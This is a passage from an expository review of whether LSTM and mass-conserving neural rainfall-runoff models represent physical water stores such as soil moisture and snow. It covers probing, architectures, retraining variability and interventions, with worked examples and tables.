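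For rivers, the main limitation of selectivity is that it doesn't measure how much of a result came from training the network. It only measures how much the probe could have produced by itself. A linear probe on running sums of rain would be highly selective for soil moisture, since the sums contain information about the soil and almost none about random targets. *Probing via Prompting* describes control tasks as a complement to random-model baselines, but the British study has controls and no random model.

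### When a filter is also a store

The match weakened when Lees and colleagues used cell states from another catchment or another season. This result is the usual reply to the sceptic, but the match would also weaken with a simple record of local rain. For example, a bucket that keeps 95 percent of its water each day retains about 0.01 percent of it after 180 days, so rain from six months earlier would barely affect its level.

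The LSTM's learned gates are a better reply, because they let it do things a running sum can't. Suppose an empty soil can hold 100 mm, and a storm delivers 150 mm. The soil fills and the other 50 mm runs off, but a running sum still counts all 150 mm. If both then lose 5 percent a day, after ten days the sum is at 90 mm and the soil is at 60 mm. An LSTM can learn to close its input gate as the soil fills, because the extra 50 mm appears in the discharge record.

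A simulation by Li and colleagues suggests that differences like this are real but hard to see in a correlation. They trained networks on simulated satellite signals from a landscape where they knew the true soil moisture. Running averages had a correlation of 0.75 with the truth, and probes on the networks that received rain had correlations between 0.72 and 0.84. The researchers then removed all further rain and calculated how much drier the soil became. They compared this effect with the estimates by regression, where a slope of 1 means that an estimate has the right size:

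| | Running averages | Probes on networks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true soil moisture | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Slope for the effect of removing rain | 0.65 | 0.80 to 1.01 |
| Rank correlation for drying speed across places | 0.40 | 0.62 to 0.98 |

The last row compares how well each method ranked places by how fast their soil dried. The networks did this clearly better than the running averages, although the gap in plain correlation was small or absent. However, these networks learned from signals that depend directly on surface wetness. Discharge reflects soil moisture much less directly, so a river network may have learned less.

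The distinction between "a filter of the weather" and "a soil store" is also questionable. The soil bucket in a hydrological model is itself a filter of past rain, and hydrologists choose its drying rate by fitting the model to discharge. If an LSTM trained on discharge learns the same filter with the same rate, there seems little reason to call the bucket a store but not the cell, although the bucket conserves water and the cell need not. The useful question is then whether training has found the right rate for each catchment.

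Comparing drying rates, as in the simulation, would distinguish a memory fitted to each catchment from a generic record of rain. Correlation distinguishes them poorly. A single filter that keeps 90 percent of its value each day has a correlation of 0.94 with soil that keeps 95 percent of its water and 0.93 with soil that keeps 80 percent, although the second soil dries more than four times as fast.

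The published correlations for soil moisture therefore don't show that training on discharge produced the match, and most of their size could come from the weather alone. The network may still have learned some hydrology, though. A network that predicts discharge well in hundreds of catchments has to convert rain into flow differently in wet and dry conditions, which a fixed running sum can't do by itself. Testing whether it does so by using the signal that the probe finds requires changing that signal inside the network.

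## The case for building water stores into the network

When a cell in an ordinary LSTM matches soil moisture, the meaning of the match is still debatable, because the cell has no units and its content can appear or vanish without any water moving. Some hydrologists avoid part of this debate by building networks whose cells hold millimetres of water, which enters only as precipitation and leaves only through gates. On this view, an internal value should be called a store only if the architecture forces it to behave like one.

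### A memory that conserves water

*MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known network of this kind, the mass-conserving LSTM. Its mass input $x_t$ is precipitation, in millimetres. Temperature, radiation, vapour pressure and the fixed catchment attributes are auxiliary inputs, which control the gates but add no water.

Each day, the input gate $i_t$ divides the precipitation among the cells. Its entries are positive and add up to 1. A redistribution matrix $R_t$ then moves water between cells. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is the share of cell $j$'s water that goes to cell $k$, so every column adds up to 1. The water in the cells before any of it leaves is

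$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t$$

The output gate $o_t$ has entries between 0 and 1, and it splits this water into a part that leaves and a part that stays:

$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t \qquad\qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

The network obtains shares that add up to 1 from the softmax function, which replaces each value $z_k$ with $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

To see that water is conserved, add up the cells. Redistribution leaves the total unchanged because each column of $R_t$ sums to 1, and the input gate adds exactly $x_t$. The two parts $h_t$ and $c_t$ add up to $m_t$. Therefore

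$$\sum_k c_{t,k} + \sum_k h_{t,k} = \sum_k c_{t-1,k} + x_t$$

This holds for any weights, including random ones. Suppose two cells hold 30 and 50 mm when 10 mm of rain falls. Cell 1 passes 10 percent of its water to cell 2, and cell 2 passes 2 percent of its water back. The input gate is (0.7, 0.3) and the output gate is (0.2, 0.04).

| Water (mm) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's stores | 30 | 50 | 80 |
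| After redistribution | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| After adding the rain | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Leaves | 7 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Stays | 28 | 52.8 | 80.8 |

In a network with built-in water stores, a value of 28 means 28 mm of water, unlike in an ordinary LSTM. Researchers could therefore compare the amounts with a measured store, which is a much stricter test than correlation.

The gates also depend on the memory, but only through each cell's share of the stored water. Hoedt and colleagues chose shares partly because large amounts would push the gates to their limits. Under these equations, if every day's precipitation doubled and all other inputs stayed the same, the gates wouldn't change, and every store and flow would exactly double. In a real catchment, the river's flow would usually more than double because evaporation has an upper limit, so a network that conserves water can still respond unrealistically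 to changes in precipitation.

### Where the rest of the rain goes

A network that sent all its water to the river would greatly overestimate discharge, because much of the rain returns to the air. In *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020) solve this by excluding one cell's outflow from the sum that predicts discharge. If cell 2 in the example were the excluded cell, the river would receive 7 mm and the other 2.2 mm would count as a loss. This loss covers evaporation, seepage into deep aquifers and any other water that leaves without passing the gauge.

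Training on discharge largely determines how much water the network discards in the long run, but not when it discards it. If 1,000 mm of precipitation falls in an average year and 400 mm reaches the river, the network has to discard about 600 mm a year. It could do this in July, when plants use the water, or in January, as long as the remaining water still produces the right discharge. A discard cell can therefore have the correct annual total but the wrong timing, which would make it a poor record of evaporation.

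Nearing and colleagues also ran an ordinary LSTM alongside the conserving cells and fed its hidden state to their gates. This lets the model keep information other than amounts of water without breaking the water balance. But it weakens the claim that the conserving cells are the stores. For example, the ordinary LSTM could track how much of the water is frozen while the conserving cells held only the total.

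### Accuracy and snow

Hoedt and colleagues trained ten mass-conserving LSTMs on 447 US catchments and compared the ensemble with ordinary LSTMs and traditional models. The table gives medians across the catchments. The traditional models in it include the one with the highest NSE (a version of HBV) and the Sacramento model.

| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows | Bias in the lowest 30% of flows |
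|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.744 | −14.7% | −24.7% |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.763 | −15.7% | 36.3% |
| HBV | 0.676 | −18.5% | 18.3% |
| Sacramento model | 0.603 | −20.4% | 37.4% |

Requiring the network to conserve mass reduces its accuracy only slightly overall. Hoedt and colleagues call their network the state of the art for flood prediction because its bias at high flows is significantly smaller than the LSTM's. But the difference is one percentage point, and both networks underestimate the highest flows by about 15 percent. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* cites four later studies in which mass-conserving networks were less accurate than an ordinary LSTM.

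Hoedt and colleagues added up the values of four cells in a network they had not trained on snow data, and compared the sum with snow water equivalent from the Snow-17 model in one catchment. They report a correlation of at least 0.91 in the text but at least 0.8 in the figure caption. The discrepancy matters because a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83 percent of the variance, and 0.8 to 64 percent.

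Even the higher value is weaker evidence than it seems, because four cells could match by chance. If the network had 64 cells, the number Frame, Kratzert and colleagues used for the same design, there would be 635,376 ways to choose four. Conservation doesn't remove the risk of a chance match, because it fixes the total amount of water in the cells but not which cells hold snow.

In the conference abstract *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, González Planet and Juez (2026) looked for cells that matched snow and evapotranspiration (evaporation plus the water that plants release) in four snow-fed basins in the Spanish Pyrenees. They used neither variable as an input. They identified the matching cells with wavelets, which break a series into fluctuations at different time scales.

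The snow cells had correlations above 0.5 in all four basins, which is a low threshold. The evapotranspiration cells reproduced the variability of the data but not its timing, so their correlation with it was low. This would be expected if discharge determines how much water the network loses but has little effect on when. González Planet and Juez point out that these cells contributed little to the predicted discharge, as a loss should. That is reasonable, but a cell that the network had learned to ignore would also contribute little.

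They found that the mass-conserving network got the volume of water in the rivers right, whereas the ordinary LSTM had substantial errors. This is an advantage for water managers. Conservation alone doesn't guarantee this accuracy, since the discard cell could have taken too much or too little water.

### When the rain record is wrong

Conserving mass helps most when the data record everything that enters and leaves. In another test, Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100. When they tested the networks on numbers up to ten times larger, the mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving network and 21.4 for the ordinary LSTM. River data are less complete than the data in this addition task, because rain gauges miss some precipitation and groundwater can cross the boundary of a catchment.

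The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that LSTMs might beat traditional models because they can learn to compensate for errors in the rainfall record, while a model that conserves water has to treat the recorded rain as correct. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this idea by running an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model on each of two precipitation datasets for 530 US catchments. The datasets differ in their long-term totals, especially in the east, so at least one must be biased.

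They concluded that strict conservation appears to reduce accuracy, and that deep learning models learn to correct for biases that vary by place and time. But conservation explained only a small part of the LSTM's lead over the traditional model. Similarly, in earlier results from Hoedt and colleagues, the LSTM's median NSE was 0.160 higher than the Sacramento model's but only 0.019 higher than the mass-conserving network's, or about 12 percent of the larger gap. A designer can therefore impose conservation and keep most of the LSTM's advantage.

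When gauges record too little precipitation, the meaning of the cells may suffer more than the accuracy of the forecasts. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river, but the gauges record only 800 mm. The network can still predict the right discharge by discarding 400 mm instead of 600 mm. Its water balance would be exact, but its estimate of evaporation would be a third too low. The error would be hard to notice because the discharge would be correct.

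The discard cell also cannot add water. Frame and colleagues note that the mass-conserving LSTM can account for unobserved losses but not unobserved sources. If springs bring in water from outside the catchment, or if the record misses so much snow that recorded precipitation falls short of discharge, the network cannot make up the difference.

### Allowing the network to add water

Nearing and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that errors in the data sometimes require models to enforce conservation only loosely. A later variant, the mass-conservation-relaxed LSTM, adds a gate $g_t$ that can remove extra water or add some. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* uses the same approach in a network called PECAN. The store becomes

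$$c_t = (1 - o_t - g_t) \odot m_t$$

Each entry of $g_t$ lies between $-o_t$ and $1 - o_t$. Suppose a cell contains 50 mm and its output gate is 0.2, so that 10 mm leaves and, without relaxation, 40 mm would stay. If $g_t$ is 0.1, only 35 mm stays and 5 mm disappears. If $g_t$ is −0.1, the cell keeps 45 mm and the network has created 5 mm. At its lower limit, $g_t$ replaces all the water that has just left.

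PECAN applies these ideas to a grid of 4 km squares instead of treating a catchment as a single unit. Each square has a fast store and a slow store, and a fixed routing model carries their outflow down the river network. The researchers built a strict and a relaxed version for the headwaters of the North Platte River in Colorado, a snowy basin of 3,688 km². They trained both on discharge from two gauges and compared their accuracy at the outlet with that of networks using basin averages.

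| NSE at the outlet | Ordinary LSTM | Strict conservation | Relaxed conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin averages, trained on this basin | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Basin averages, trained on 532 basins | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| PECAN | – | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Relaxation improved accuracy in two of the three comparisons. The PECAN comparison is less clear than the one in the middle row, because the relaxed version also had more channels and received 180 days of weather instead of 60. Strict conservation also beat an ordinary LSTM, although this result comes from only one basin.

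In PECAN's published equations, some water passes from the fast store to the slow one, but no term subtracts it from the fast store. If the code follows these equations, even the strict version counts that water twice. The researchers plan to release the code on publication, which should show whether it does.

#### Right over time, wrong in space

Averaged over the basin, PECAN's stores had correlations of up to 0.8 with soil moisture from SMAP's Level-4 product, on both daily and monthly scales. In the strict version, the fast store followed surface moisture more closely and the slow store followed moisture in the top metre. This difference was less clear in the relaxed version.

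The sceptic's argument about shared weather applies here too, because a conserving cell with fixed gates is a leaky bucket. The division between fast and slow stores also comes partly from the design, which gives each store a role.

The spatial match was much weaker. SMAP's wettest area was in the southwest of the basin, while PECAN stored most water along the western ridge and in the southeast. The researchers warn that SMAP is not a definitive reference, partly because its grid is coarser than PECAN's. PECAN's pattern was closer to that of VIC, an established hydrological model that the researchers ran with the same precipitation data. That shared data could have produced the pattern in both models, so their agreement doesn't show that SMAP was wrong.

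#### Snow that left too early

PECAN apparently discarded much of the winter's precipitation instead of storing it as snow until the spring. Its discard flux, which should mostly represent evapotranspiration, began to rise in November and peaked around February. It was close to zero in summer, when VIC's estimate of evapotranspiration was high in the mountains. The discard flux had a monthly correlation above 0.9 with precipitation, but a weak or negative one with VIC's evapotranspiration.

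The strict version then had too little water for the June melt and underestimated the discharge. The relaxed version corrected this by adding water in May and June. The researchers interpret the added water as compensation for snow storage that the model did not represent. Relaxation was meant to account for water missing from the precipitation record, but here it replaced water that the model had received as input and then removed.

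The short input window probably explains part of this. PECAN starts each prediction with empty stores, so with 60 days of weather, a prediction for 15 June uses only precipitation that fell from 17 April onwards. The basin's snowpack peaks around April, so most of the snow fell too early to be included. Training on winter days also doesn't penalize discarding snow that would melt months later. A longer window is not a complete solution. The relaxed version's 180 days reach back to mid-December, but the researchers found no clearer snow store in it, possibly because its ability to create water made one less necessary.

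PECAN is therefore built on more physical rules than an ordinary LSTM, but it handles snow less realistically than the ordinary networks in which Kratzert and colleagues found snow cells. PECAN's developers recommend treating its states as "hydrologically informed latent representations" unless further checks support a more specific meaning.

### The mass-conserving perceptron

A different design gives evaporation its own gate. Wang and Gupta (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations of Catchment-Scale Rainfall-Runoff*, build networks from a unit called the mass-conserving perceptron. Each unit holds a single store $X_t$, which changes from one day to the next according to

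$$X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t - G^O_t X_t - G^L_t X_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the precipitation, $G^O_t$ is the share of the store that flows to the river, and $G^L_t$ is the share lost to the air. The unit keeps the remaining share, $1 - G^O_t - G^L_t$. For example, a unit that holds 100 mm, with an output gate of 0.05 and a loss gate of 0.02, sends 5 mm to the river and 2 mm to the air. If 10 mm of rain falls, it starts the next day with 103 mm.

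In the basic version, the output gate opens as the store fills, and the loss gate opens as potential evapotranspiration rises. Wang and Gupta also prevent the loss from exceeding potential evapotranspiration, so the unit can't discard large amounts of snow in January, when the air can take up little water. This makes it more plausible to call the loss evapotranspiration than it is for PECAN's discard flux, although the loss still has to absorb errors in the precipitation data within that limit.

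Wang and Gupta combine units in two ways. They can divide the precipitation among the units, much as different parts of a catchment receive different shares of it. Or they can give every unit all of the precipitation and take a weighted average of the outflows, with weights that add up to 1. In the second arrangement, each unit is an alternative model of the whole catchment, so adding the units' stores together doesn't give the total water.

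Output weights can also relax conservation for the network as a whole while each unit still conserves water. If the weights add up to 1.1, for example, the river receives 10 percent more water than the units' average outflow, which could correct for rain that the gauges missed. This is easier to interpret than PECAN's relaxation because the correction is a fixed factor and can't make up for a missing snowpack in June.

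#### How many stores a river needs

In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) used these units to ask how many stores are needed to predict discharge. For each of 513 US catchments, they trained models with one to five states, including small LSTMs. They measured accuracy with a rescaled Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and average flow. A score of 1 is perfect, and a constant prediction of the average flow scores 0.

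The median score rose from 0.83 with one state to 0.89 when the models could have two, but only to 0.90 when they could have five. Scores for LSTMs on their own rose from 0.81 to about 0.88 with the second state and changed little after that. The absolute scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers divided individual days among training and testing instead of holding back whole years.

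The connections between states also mattered. Wang and Gupta let the gates of one unit depend on the water in another, so a soil unit could release more water when the snowpack was deep. No water moves along these connections. Models with at most two connected states had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for models with up to five unconnected states.

If two interacting states are enough for most catchments, an ordinary LSTM would gain little accuracy in predicting discharge by tracking snow, groundwater and four layers of soil separately. The probes of Lees and colleagues may have found moisture at all four depths partly because moisture levels at those depths vary together. But their network modelled 669 catchments at once, so it could have needed more states than a model of any single river.

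The study also shows how a store can stop representing the quantity it was named for. Wang and Gupta first trained some units on snow data and gave them explicit rules for separating snow from rain. They then adjusted the combined models to match discharge. They say the states may no longer keep their original roles after this step and shouldn't be taken as literal snow and soil stores. Models with different internal structures also predicted discharge almost equally well, which is another case of equifinality.

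### How much physics to build in

One response is to add more rules, so that a store must resemble soil in more ways than conserving water. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, did this one step at a time with a single perceptron unit in 15 US catchments. They capped the store's capacity at the soil's thickness times the share of its volume that is pore space, which would be 400 mm for a metre of soil with 40 percent pore space. In further steps, they limited how fast rain could soak in and allowed water to drain downwards out of the soil.

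Adding processes generally improved accuracy, and the best versions were nearly as accurate as an LSTM. But adding downward drainage improved accuracy considerably in dry and snowy catchments and reduced it in rainy ones. Water drains through soil in rainy places too, so a rule can describe a real process and still make the model less accurate. The rules therefore have to be tested for each type of catchment, and choosing them by accuracy alone may favour the wrong ones.

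Reviewers have raised a similar objection to *Extracting Interpretable Representation of Catchment Hydrological Processes with Deep Learning* (2026), a preprint that places an LSTM inside a mass-conserving bucket model. The model's learned relationships were stable when the researchers repeated the training. One referee replied that this shows the optimisation is reliable under the chosen structure, but not that the relationships are physically correct. The researchers also interpreted the water left over in the balance as groundwater flowing between catchments. The referee questioned this because errors in precipitation or discharge could leave the same remainder.

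A stronger remedy is to train the stores on measurements of what they are supposed to contain. Hoedt and colleagues suggest using soil moisture or groundwater observations to guide a particular cell, and Wang and Gupta recommend training and testing on several such variables together with discharge. This would give designers a much better reason to name the cells after these variables, at least where the measurements are good. It would also change the question, because soil moisture would no longer be unobserved.

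## Whether retrained networks hold the same states

Training the same LSTM twice from different random starts produces two networks that predict discharge about equally well but have different values in their cells. This is a difficulty for the view that such networks learn physical stores, because the catchment has only one soil moisture. It also gives hydrologists who prefer to build stores into the network an argument for doing so. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether soil moisture must occupy a particular cell or only be recoverable from all the cells together.

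### When only the software changes

*The Unreliable Narrator* (2026), a conference abstract by Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez, reports that retraining a network can change its cell states even with the same random start. The researchers had set out to compare networks trained with and without a catchment's discharge record, but they had not kept the original software environment, and the cell states changed when they rebuilt it. Changing the version of CUDA (Nvidia's software for calculations on graphics processors), PyTorch (the library that trains the network) or another library was enough to cause this. When they kept the software, random seed and data the same, every run gave identical cell states and predictions.

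Rounding is a likely reason that retraining a network with a new software version gives a different result. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A version that adds numbers in a different order therefore gets slightly different results, and thousands of training steps can amplify the difference until it is about as large as the difference from a new random start.

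In one catchment, the NSE was 0.88 ± 0.01 across software environments, although the mean and spread of the cell states changed noticeably. When Nagumo and colleagues treated this catchment as ungauged, leaving its discharge out of the training, the NSE dropped to 0.31 ± 0.15. The software now had a considerable effect on accuracy, but the cell states varied only as much as before. The amount of variation in the cell states therefore did not indicate how reliable the predictions were.

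Nagumo and colleagues argue that researchers should establish this kind of stability before giving internal values a physical meaning, and they cite Lees and colleagues as an example of this interpretation. Yet Lees and colleagues report that their probe results held when they retrained the LSTM with a different random seed.

Both findings can be right because they concern different things. Nagumo and colleagues compared the cell states themselves. Lees and colleagues must have fitted a new probe to each network, since probe weights fitted to one network's cells would be meaningless for another's.

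The mean of the cell states can also change without any change in what they encode, because a network makes the same predictions if its cells change sign or swap places and its weights change to match. A network with 64 cells has more than $10^{108}$ versions that differ only in the order and signs of their cells and make identical predictions.

### One cell and twenty histories

Sign changes can't explain every case. De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, examined networks with a single cell, so there were no cells to reorder. They wanted to reduce the number of cells because LSTM studies often use between 20 and 365, while most traditional models that treat a catchment as one unit have two to six states.

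Their design, HydroLSTM, differs from a standard LSTM in two ways. It runs the cell state through the whole record without resetting it, and its gates receive the weather of many past days instead of just the current one. The input gate, for example, becomes

$$i_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau=0}^{m} W_{i,\tau}\, x_{t-\tau} + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of past days. The other gates and the candidate change in the same way.

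De la Fuente and colleagues trained HydroLSTM and a standard LSTM separately on each of ten US catchments. They tried 1 to 16 cells and up to 256 past days of input, with 20 random starts for every setting. HydroLSTM needed only one cell for good accuracy in nine of the catchments. In three of those nine, the standard LSTM needed 16 cells to match it.

A model with fewer cells can still be larger. For the South Fork of Williams Fork, a snowy catchment in Colorado, the best HydroLSTM had one cell and took 256 days of precipitation and evapotranspiration as input. By the published equations, it has about 2,050 learned parameters before the output layer, compared with about 350 for the eight-cell LSTM that performed as well. Much of HydroLSTM's record of the past is in the inputs to its gates, so its cell holds only part of its memory.

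The 20 one-cell networks for this catchment were accurate, with a mean Kling–Gupta efficiency above 0.85, but their cells followed no common course over time. De la Fuente and colleagues explain this by the output equation, $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$. Training constrains the product, which determines the discharge, but only weakly constrains how the network divides it between the output gate and the cell. Two networks could produce the same hidden state over three days as follows:

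| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, both networks | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Output gate, network A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cell, network A | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| Output gate, network B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cell, network B | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Network A's cell rises and falls, while network B's falls throughout. A's cell has the same value on days 1 and 3, but B's has different values on those days, so no formula applied to A's cell alone could reproduce B's. If the amount of snow differed between those two days, a probe could in principle read it from B's cell but not from A's.

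This is stronger evidence against physical labels than the software result, but it is narrower in scope. De la Fuente and colleagues tracked the cell's state over time in one catchment, using a design whose gates are unusually unconstrained. They suggest that training on several catchments at once, with information about each, might constrain the cell more. The LSTM that Lees and colleagues probed was trained on 669 catchments, which may be one reason their results held up after retraining.

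The gate weights were more consistent than the cells. Individual weights varied widely between the 20 networks, but in the snowy catchment the weights on evapotranspiration, which depends largely on temperature, stayed high for the most recent 10 to 20 days. A snowpack could plausibly take that long to warm up and start melting. In a rain-fed catchment on the Eel River in California, the weights on precipitation were high for the latest day and declined quickly for earlier days. The networks seem to have learned similar river responses to the weather but stored different information in their cells.

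### A seasonal pattern the forecast can do without

Hydrologists also combine the two kinds of model by using an LSTM to set the parameters of a traditional one. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) did this in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* with HBV, which has 20 parameters to set and stores for snow, soil and groundwater. Their LSTM produced a new set of parameters for each one-year window of weather.

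In most of the 531 US catchments, the parameters hardly changed from one window to the next, but in a few they followed the seasons. In one of these, the soil's capacity, the evaporation coefficient and the rate of drainage to groundwater all peaked at the same time of year, while the snowmelt factor peaked when the other three were lowest. A reader could easily take this pattern for something the LSTM had learned about the catchment.

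Poudel and Steinschneider tested whether varying the parameters improved accuracy by running HBV once with parameters that the LSTM updated every 60 days and once with a single fixed set. Accuracy was almost the same, even in the 20 catchments where the parameters varied most, and updating them daily instead made no difference. They conclude that the variation "may reflect" equifinality rather than changes in the catchment.

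The result concerns HBV's parameters, not an LSTM's cells, and Poudel and Steinschneider limit it to networks that produce one set of parameters per window. They also cite an experiment in which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues let LSTMs set daily parameters for three model structures, one of which was deliberately nonsensical. All three were about as accurate as an LSTM alone, so a flexible network can evidently compensate for water stores that make no physical sense.

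### Two stores as a sum and a difference

None of this rules out that retrained LSTMs encode the same stores in different ways. The argument is easiest to see in a linear system, with state $s_t$, weather $u_t$ and discharge $y_t$:

$$s_t = A\,s_{t-1} + B\,u_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C\,s_t$$

Multiply the state by any invertible matrix $T$ and call the result $z_t = T s_t$. Substituting $s_t = T^{-1} z_t$ into both equations gives

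$$z_t = TAT^{-1} z_{t-1} + TB\,u_t \qquad\qquad y_t = CT^{-1} z_t$$

The new system has different internal values but gives the same discharge for any weather. A linear probe works equally well on both systems, because if the weights $w$ recover soil moisture from the original state, the weights $wT^{-1}$ give the same estimate from the new one ($wT^{-1}z_t = w s_t$).

Suppose that a catchment has a fast store, which keeps half its water each day, and a slow store, which keeps 90 percent. Each receives half the rain, and whatever leaves goes to the river:

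$$F_t = 0.5\,F_{t-1} + 0.5\,P_t \qquad S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + 0.5\,P_t \qquad Q_t = 0.5\,F_t + 0.1\,S_t$$

One network could have a cell for each store. Another could have a cell for the sum, $p_t = F_t + S_t$, and a cell for the difference, $q_t = S_t - F_t$. Its equations would be

$$p_t = 0.7\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,q_{t-1} + P_t \qquad q_t = 0.2\,p_{t-1} + 0.7\,q_{t-1} \qquad Q_t = 0.3\,p_t - 0.2\,q_t$$

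If 20 mm of rain falls once on empty stores, both networks predict the same discharge:

| Day | Fast store (mm) | Slow store (mm) | Sum cell | Difference cell | Discharge (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 7.29 | 8.54 | 6.04 | 1.354 |

The difference cell rises while both stores are draining, so it can't be a store of water. But adding half the difference to half the sum gives exactly the slow store, and subtracting it gives exactly the fast one. Lees and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they noted that an LSTM could model a process as the difference between two cells.

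A search for single cells would be misleading here. With independent daily rain, the sum cell has a correlation of 0.96 with the slow store and 0.85 with the fast one, so a researcher might well name it after the slow store even though it contains both. Kratzert and colleagues found several cells that followed both soil storages in their reference model, and this kind of mixing could explain them.

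In the second network, each cell takes up 20 percent of the other's value every day. An LSTM can't mix its stores this freely, because one cell can affect another only through the hidden state and the gates. A mass-conserving network could not use the difference cell at all, because its cells hold amounts of water, which can't be negative. Two of its cells could still swap roles after retraining.

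A diagonal state-space model restricts the mixing further, because each entry of its memory decays at its own rate without taking anything from the others. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model was more accurate than an LSTM across 531 US catchments. If a model of this type is purely linear and all the rates differ, retraining can only reorder or rescale the entries. That would rule out the sum and difference cells, but the entries still wouldn't have to be physical stores. For example, if the fast store drained into the slow one, a diagonal model would have to represent the two as mixtures.

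### Where the argument stops

A matrix $T$ is guaranteed to relate the states of two networks only if both are minimal linear systems that give the same discharge for all possible weather. In a minimal system, the weather can change every part of the state, and every part can be inferred from the discharge over time. An LSTM with 64 cells is probably far from minimal, and retrained networks can differ in their spare cells without affecting discharge.

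A network could also predict the river perfectly without tracking water that never reaches the gauge. Suppose that some of the rain feeds a deep aquifer, which drains into the next valley and keeps 99 percent of its water each day. Even if the network left the aquifer out, a linear probe on the fast and slow stores would have a correlation of about 0.60 with it, because the same rain fills all three. Probes could then give similar results on every retrained network for a store that none of them needs.

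Real networks are non-linear, so some other reversible function may have to replace the matrix $T$. A linear probe could then succeed on one network and fail on another that contains the same information, as it would for the velocity in the pendulum network. A lower probe score after retraining would therefore not prove that the memory had lost information about soil moisture. The one-cell HydroLSTMs also show that two accurate networks need not hold equivalent information in their cells.

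Networks that differed only by a matrix $T$ would predict the same discharge everywhere, including in a catchment left out of training. In Nagumo and colleagues' ungauged test, the NSE was 0.31 ± 0.15, which is incompatible with identical predictions. The networks may have encoded the same soil moisture but converted it into discharge differently, or they may have encoded different things.

Retrained networks can disagree somewhat in their predictions even when their NSE is stable at 0.88, as in the gauged case. Each network leaves 12 percent of the variance in discharge unexplained. If their errors were independent, the mean squared difference between two networks' predictions would be 24 percent of the variance in discharge. Their errors are probably quite correlated, since all the networks rely on the same weather records, and this would make the difference smaller.

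### Refitting the probe many times

A direct test would train several dozen LSTMs on the same catchments, with different random seeds and software versions, and keep those that predict discharge with nearly equal accuracy. Researchers would then fit a new probe to each network using the same years and catchments, and test it on other years and catchments. Lees and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so their British study would be a practical place to start.

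Accurate probes alone would not show that two networks hold the same state. If each network's probe has a correlation of 0.85 with ERA5-Land, the correlation between the two probes' estimates could range from 0.45 to 1. If their errors were independent, it would be about 0.72, and the networks would have little in common beyond what each shares with the reanalysis. A correlation of 0.99 would mean that the estimates match even where they differ from ERA5-Land, which would be much better evidence of a common internal quantity than another set of 0.85 correlations with ERA5-Land.

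Researchers could also compare two networks without using soil moisture, by fitting a linear map from one network's 64 cells to the other's. If the map accurately predicted the second network's cells in years not used to fit it, the two memories would differ mainly in how their cells encode the same information. Cells that don't affect the predicted discharge could lower the map's accuracy, so it would make sense to give more weight to the parts of the memory that do.

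Both comparisons should include untrained networks as a baseline and exclude the average seasonal cycle. If the trained networks then agreed much more closely than the untrained ones, training would have led them to represent the same quantity, even if in different cells. If probes of the trained networks disagreed although the networks predicted discharge equally well, and non-linear probes did no better, it would be hard to argue that a network must represent soil moisture to forecast river discharge.

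## Whether the forecast depends on the encoded store

Even if every retrained network encoded the same soil moisture, the forecasts might not depend on it. A successful probe shows only that soil moisture can be calculated from the cells. The network uses that information if changing the encoded soil moisture would change its predicted discharge.

Suppose two cells both store the amount of water in the soil in millimetres, but the network calculates discharge as 0.1 times cell A and ignores cell B. A probe on either cell has a correlation of 1 with soil moisture, so the correlation can't show which cell the forecast depends on. Adding 10 to cell A raises the discharge by 1 mm, while adding 10 to cell B has no effect.

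Lees and colleagues argue that the stores must have helped with the prediction, which makes such unused copies less likely but doesn't rule them out. A more direct test is an intervention, which changes a network's internal values to see how its output responds. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, also distinguishes decoding a physical quantity from showing that the model uses it.

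### Making the soil wetter inside the network

If a linear probe has weights $\beta$, researchers can raise its reading by $\delta$ by adding a multiple of those weights to the cell state:

$$c'_t = c_t + \delta\,\frac{\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}$$

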